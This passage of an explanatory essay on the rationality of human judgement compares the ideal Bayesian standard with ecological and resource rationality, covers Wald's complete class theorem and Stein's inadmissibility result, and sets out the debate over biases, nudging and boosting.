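The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. The statistician I. J. Good imagined an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals only part of that knowledge. The person can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows instead of about mathematics. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, suggested considering only possibilities that someone could check in a finite number of steps. This doesn't help with π, because anyone with enough time can compute the digit. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane kept omniscience as the ideal but measured how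 incoherent a person's probabilities are. On their view, the person who says 10 per cent for each digit still falls short of the ideal, but some departures from it are worse than others.

Calculation is a problem even when a person can list every possibility. A full set of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient contains more than a billion numbers (2³⁰ − 1). A Bayesian network needs no more than 240 if each fact depends directly on at most three others. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network. Three years later Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is also NP-hard to approximate those probabilities to within a guaranteed fixed margin.

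These results concern the hardest networks, and many others are easy to handle. Simple rules can also raise hard problems, as Michael Schmitt and Laura Martignon showed when they proved that finding the order of cues that makes the fewest mistakes on known data is also NP-hard. Take-the-best avoids this problem by ordering the cues by validity, which is easy but not always best. Intractability is a reason not to advise people to calculate exactly, but it doesn't favour heuristics over the shortcuts a Bayesian could take. It also limits the use of the ideal for grading, because psychologists can't compare people's answers with a number that nobody can calculate.

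### Judging a rule by where people use it

Gigerenzer, Peter Todd, Ralph Hertwig and others propose ecological rationality as an alternative. On this view, no method of reasoning is better in general, because how well a method works depends on the environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to judging how a bird feeds. A bird does better by picking insects off leaves where they sit on the plants, and by chasing them through the air where most are flying.

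Proponents therefore specify each rule as a series of steps: where to look for information, when to stop looking and how to decide. They then ask in which environments the rule succeeds, measuring success by results such as accuracy, speed or money earned. By this standard, inconsistent beliefs are a mistake only if the inconsistency leads to worse results.

The difficulty is deciding which environment counts. Suppose a simple rule is right 80 per cent of the time in one environment and 40 per cent in another, while a more complicated method is right 65 per cent of the time in both. The simple rule does better overall only if a person meets the first environment more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Judging which method is rational for this person therefore requires an estimate of how often they will meet each environment, which amounts to setting a prior over environments.

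Gigerenzer's group can reply that people learn from feedback which rule works, as they did in the experiment about creditworthy companies. This is a good answer when feedback is frequent and the environment is stable, but a weaker one for decisions that people make once or twice in a lifetime, such as choosing a career.

Researchers can also choose the environment after seeing where a rule succeeds, and then any rule that ever works would count as rational somewhere. The contest on 20 data sets was fairly safe from this objection, because half of them came from a textbook on regression, the method that lost.

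The Stanford Encyclopedia also points out that take-the-best is quick only for someone who already knows the validities of the cues and has put them in order. Learning the validities and sorting the cues take effort, which the usual count of cues per question leaves out.

### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Resource rationality is a standard that includes this effort. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best rule for a person as the rule h that maximises

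E[u(result)] − E[cost].

Here u(result) measures how good the resulting judgement or decision is, and the cost is the time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. E is the expected value of each when the person uses h. The person can choose only among rules that a human brain can carry out.

Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and the evidence gives the left box a 70 per cent chance of containing it. Working out that probability exactly takes a person 20p worth of time. A quick mental simulation takes 2p worth of time and points to the left box 70 per cent of the time. Someone who follows one simulation finds the prize with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

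| Method | Finds the prize | Expected gain, £1 prize | Expected gain, £10 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50p | £5.00 |
| One simulation | 58% | 56p | £5.78 |
| Majority of three simulations | 61% | 55p | £6.08 |
| Majority of five simulations | 63% | 53p | £6.25 |
| Exact calculation | 70% | 50p | £6.80 |

For a £1 prize, the person does best to run one simulation, and so chooses the left box only 70 per cent of the time. Psychologists usually count this habit, called probability matching, as an error. For a £10 prize, the person does better to calculate exactly.

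Lieder and Griffiths describe a similar analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, who asked how many simulations would earn a person the most per unit of time. The best number was one if acting on a decision took at most three times as long as a simulation. The best number rises with the stakes, and in experiments people move away from probability matching when there is more money to win.

People don't have to solve the formula themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, learning and childhood development have mostly given people good rules already. This avoids the regress of thinking about how much to think, but it assumes that the rules those processes produced are good. Lieder and Griffiths also point out that people face little pressure to be accurate about things that rarely affect their decisions. Someone with mistaken beliefs about astronomy could therefore be resource-rational,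 which is hard to accept if the standard is meant for judging whether beliefs are correct.

Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely clear whether they mean to set a standard. They say resource rationality is not a fully developed theory for assessing human judgements, but later call it a more realistic normative standard and suggest redefining "cognitive bias" as a departure from it. In a commentary published with their article, the philosopher Matteo Colombo asks what gives this standard its authority. The arguments for maximising expected utility don't obviously apply once the time and effort of thinking are taken into account, and it is not clear how far short of the standard a person can fall before counting as irrational.

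### Choosing the costs

A researcher who is free to choose the costs can make almost any error look like a sensible economy. Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues (2021), in *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference*, give an example without intending it as a criticism. They imagine a mind that starts from the Bayesian posterior but prefers beliefs that are cheap to hold. It chooses the belief that minimises

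distance from the Bayesian posterior + λ × cost of the belief,

where λ sets how much the cost matters. They consider two plausible costs. Under the first, precise beliefs are expensive, perhaps because they require more activity in the brain. Under the second, it is expensive to believe that the world is unpredictable, because such a world is harder to cope with.

Suppose a coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time and λ is 0.5. By their formulas, a person who has seen very many tosses will estimate the chance of heads at 35 per cent on average under the first cost, and at about 10 per cent under the second. A psychologist who found either error could therefore explain it as a rational use of limited resources.

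Lieder and Griffiths recognise this danger. They say that the best rule can serve as a standard only when researchers have established a person's limits independently, for example by measuring memory or processing speed. If researchers have to estimate the limits from the behaviour they want to explain, they should test the model on other behaviour. In another commentary, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs complain that studies of memory, attention and reasoning each assume different limits. They propose that all these studies use a single limit on how much information the mind can carry.

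Such measurements are difficult in practice. Lieder and Griffiths describe research on planning in which people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time spent on them, and agreed with the best strategy about 55 per cent of the time. Figures like these are more informative than calling people rational or irrational, but they are only as good as the researchers' estimate of how much time and effort should count against the quality of a decision.

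Some errors are hard to explain by limited resources. Mandelbaum, Won and colleagues, in *Can resources save rationality?*, point to "anti-Bayesian" effects, in which people change their minds in the opposite direction to what Bayes' rule requires. In one example, an illusion, a heavy box feels heavier by itself than when lifted with lighter boxes, although adding boxes can only add weight. A shortage of time or memory might explain why someone updates too little, but it less easily explains why they update in the wrong direction.

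### What limits can excuse

Defenders of the ideal Bayesian argue that a lack of time or memory can excuse a departure from Bayes' rule, and may even make it wise, but doesn't make the answer correct. Similarly, someone who has two seconds to multiply 17 by 24 and says 400 has done well, but the correct answer is still 408.

This defence works best where the prior and the model are known, as with Edwards's poker chips. A person who says 75 per cent when the answer is 97 has made an error, whatever the reason. The defence works less well where nobody knows the right prior, because there is no agreed answer to compare the person's with. One can still say that a Bayesian with the right prior would have done better, but that doesn't help anyone find that prior.

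Defenders can then appeal to coherence, which a person can check without knowing the environment. Suppose an economist puts the chance that a recession will begin in the first half of the year at 30 per cent, in the second half at 30 per cent, and at some point in the year at 50 per cent. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, since the first two add up to 60. The accuracy arguments for probability imply that some coherent set of answers would score better whatever happens. Here 26.7, 26.7 and 53.3 per cent would do so, but the total Brier score would improve by only about 0.003. If the true chance of a recession during the year is 10 per cent, the economist loses much more accuracy by overestimating it than by being incoherent.

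The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that simple rules also depend on coherence. A person using take-the-best must rank the cues. If the soccer cue ranked above the capital cue, the capital cue above the exposition cue, and the exposition cue above the soccer cue, there would be no first cue to check. People who design such rules also compare how accurate the rules are and prefer the more accurate one, so they can't give up consistent comparison altogether.

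These arguments support requiring some coherence, but less than the full Bayesian ideal requires. A person can rank cues consistently without having a probability for everything, and use the ranking without revising any beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Is every good rule Bayesian under some prior?

Another defence is that successful rules are themselves Bayesian. Parpart and colleagues argued this when they derived tallying and take-the-best from extreme priors. A more general argument starts from the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s.

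A bag contains either 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue chips, or the reverse. A person draws one chip and says which colour is in the majority. The table shows how often four rules give the wrong answer for each mix.

| Rule | Wrong if mostly red | Wrong if mostly blue | Best when the prior for mostly red is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say red | 0% | 100% | 70% or more |
| Name the colour drawn | 30% | 30% | 30% to 70% |
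| Always say blue | 100% | 0% | 30% or less |
| Name the other colour | 70% | 70% | never |

The last rule is worse than naming the colour drawn, whichever bag it is. Statisticians call such a rule inadmissible, which means that another rule is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The other three rules are admissible, and each is what a Bayesian would do under some prior.

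Wald proved that this holds generally. With finitely many possible states, and under certain mathematical conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule under some prior. With infinitely many states, the theorem has to include limits of Bayesian rules. For example, if a slope could be any number, reporting the sample slope unadjusted is not the best rule under any prior that adds up to one, but it is the limit of Bayesian rules as the prior gets wider.

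The theorem doesn't cover every successful rule, because a rule can do well compared with the usual alternatives and still be inadmissible. In the 1950s Charles Stein showed that the very common practice of estimating three or more unrelated quantities by their sample averages is inadmissible when the score is total squared error. Pulling all the estimates towards a fixed point by a suitable amount gives a lower expected error whatever the true values are.

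Even when a rule is admissible, the theorem provides a prior only for that problem, and the person may not actually hold that prior. The prior that leads to tallying is odd because it makes all the cues almost useless. A Bayesian who held it would choose the city with more cues in its favour, but would put the chance of being right barely above 50 per cent. Someone who tallies and feels 75 per cent sure makes the same choice without sharing the prior.

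If any prior will do, calling a rule Bayesian means little more than that no other rule beats it everywhere. This still rules out naming the colour that wasn't drawn, but it allows a person to ignore the chip and always say red. If the two kinds of bag are equally common, that person is wrong 50 per cent of the time, while someone who names the colour drawn is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Judging which of them reasons better requires knowing how common each kind of bag is, which can't be derived from the theorem.

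The ideal Bayesian can therefore serve as a standard only if its prior and model come from somewhere other than the behaviour it is used to judge. For example, a Bayesian model can reproduce the illusion with the heavy box if its prior favours suitable volumes and densities. This may be the true explanation, but the fit alone doesn't show that people were reasoning well. Researchers would have to show that the prior matches the objects people normally lift.

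The theorem also doesn't help outside small worlds, because Wald assumed a known set of possible states and a known probability of the data in each one. A person facing Gigerenzer's kind of uncertainty lacks both.

### The dispute over the "bias bias"

The choice of standard affects policy. Some behavioural economists argue that people's judgements are systematically biased, that education does little to correct this and that the biases are harmful. They conclude that governments should "nudge" people towards better decisions, for example by changing what happens if someone does nothing. Gigerenzer rejects all three premises. He accuses behavioural economics of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error or no error at all.

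Part of this charge is that the answer researchers treat as correct may be wrong. In a problem by Kahneman and Tversky, 85 per cent of a city's cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness to an accident involving a cab says that it was blue. In a test with equal numbers of both colours, the witness was right 80 per cent of the time. People's median estimate of the probability that the cab was blue was 80 per cent, but Bayes' rule gives 12/29, or 41 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that this calculation needs a theory of how witnesses decide what to say.

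A witness who knows that most cabs are green might say "blue" only when the impression is strong. In a standard model of perception, a witness with the same eyesight who wanted to be right as often as possible would identify about 42 per cent of blue cabs as blue and mistake only 3 per cent of green ones for blue. If that witness says "blue", the probability that the cab was blue is about 71 per cent. How far the participants' answer was from the correct one therefore depends on an assumption that the problem leaves open, though this doesn't show that they reasoned in this way.

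People may also be judging how often a pattern appears in a long sequence, even when asked about a short one. Many expect three heads followed by a tail to be more likely than four heads in a row, although each has a 1 in 16 chance in four tosses. Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren pointed out that people see longer sequences. In 20 tosses, the first pattern appears at least once about 75 per cent of the time and the second only 48 per cent, because runs of four heads tend to cluster. It is still a mistake to think that a tail is more likely after three heads, but the intuition could come from accurate experience.

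Gigerenzer disputes the premise that education does little, citing training in natural frequencies. These replace percentages with counts of people, as in the earlier example where 16 of the 114 people who tested positive were ill. In one study, 21 per cent of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant when given the information as conditional probabilities. After training, 87 per cent could. In another study, a two-hour course raised students' correct answers from 10 to 90 per cent, and the improvement lasted at least three months. Gigerenzer favours teaching people such skills, an approach known as "boosting", over nudging them.

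These studies are good evidence that people can learn. They are also evidence of a real bias, since most of the doctors misunderstood a common test before the training. The studies also use the Bayesian answer as the standard. When the base rate and the accuracy of the test are known, Gigerenzer and his opponents agree on the right answer.

Gigerenzer's evidence on whether inconsistent choices harm people comes from a literature search he published with Hal Arkes and Hertwig in 2016. In more than 100 studies of intransitive choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, they found none showing that anyone could exploit a person indefinitely. Hundreds of studies on how the wording of a choice affects people provided little evidence that the effect was harmful. Gigerenzer acknowledges that this lack of evidence does not prove there is no harm. Few of these studies set out to measure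 health, wealth or happiness, so they could easily have missed an effect.

Kahneman and Tversky answered an earlier version of Gigerenzer's criticism in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they regarded the dispute as merely terminological. They also pointed out that people make errors about frequencies as well as probabilities, and the evidence supports them. In one well-known problem, 77 per cent of people judged "A and B" more likely than A when asked about probabilities, and 27 per cent still did when asked about frequencies. But the dispute is not only about words, because whether an answer of 80 per cent in the cab problem is an error depends on which model of the witness is right.

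The case for nudging doesn't have to rest on the Bayesian ideal. James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian studied older employees at seven American companies that added money to their employees' retirement savings. The employees could withdraw the money without a penalty. At the average company, 36 per cent of them still saved too little to receive the full contribution, and lost about 1.6 per cent of their annual pay. Explaining this to some of them made hardly any difference. We can tell that these employees were giving up money without knowing their priors. Some may have thought it wasn't worth the paperwork, and resource rationality does take such effort into account, but enrolling them automatically would have spared them that effort too.
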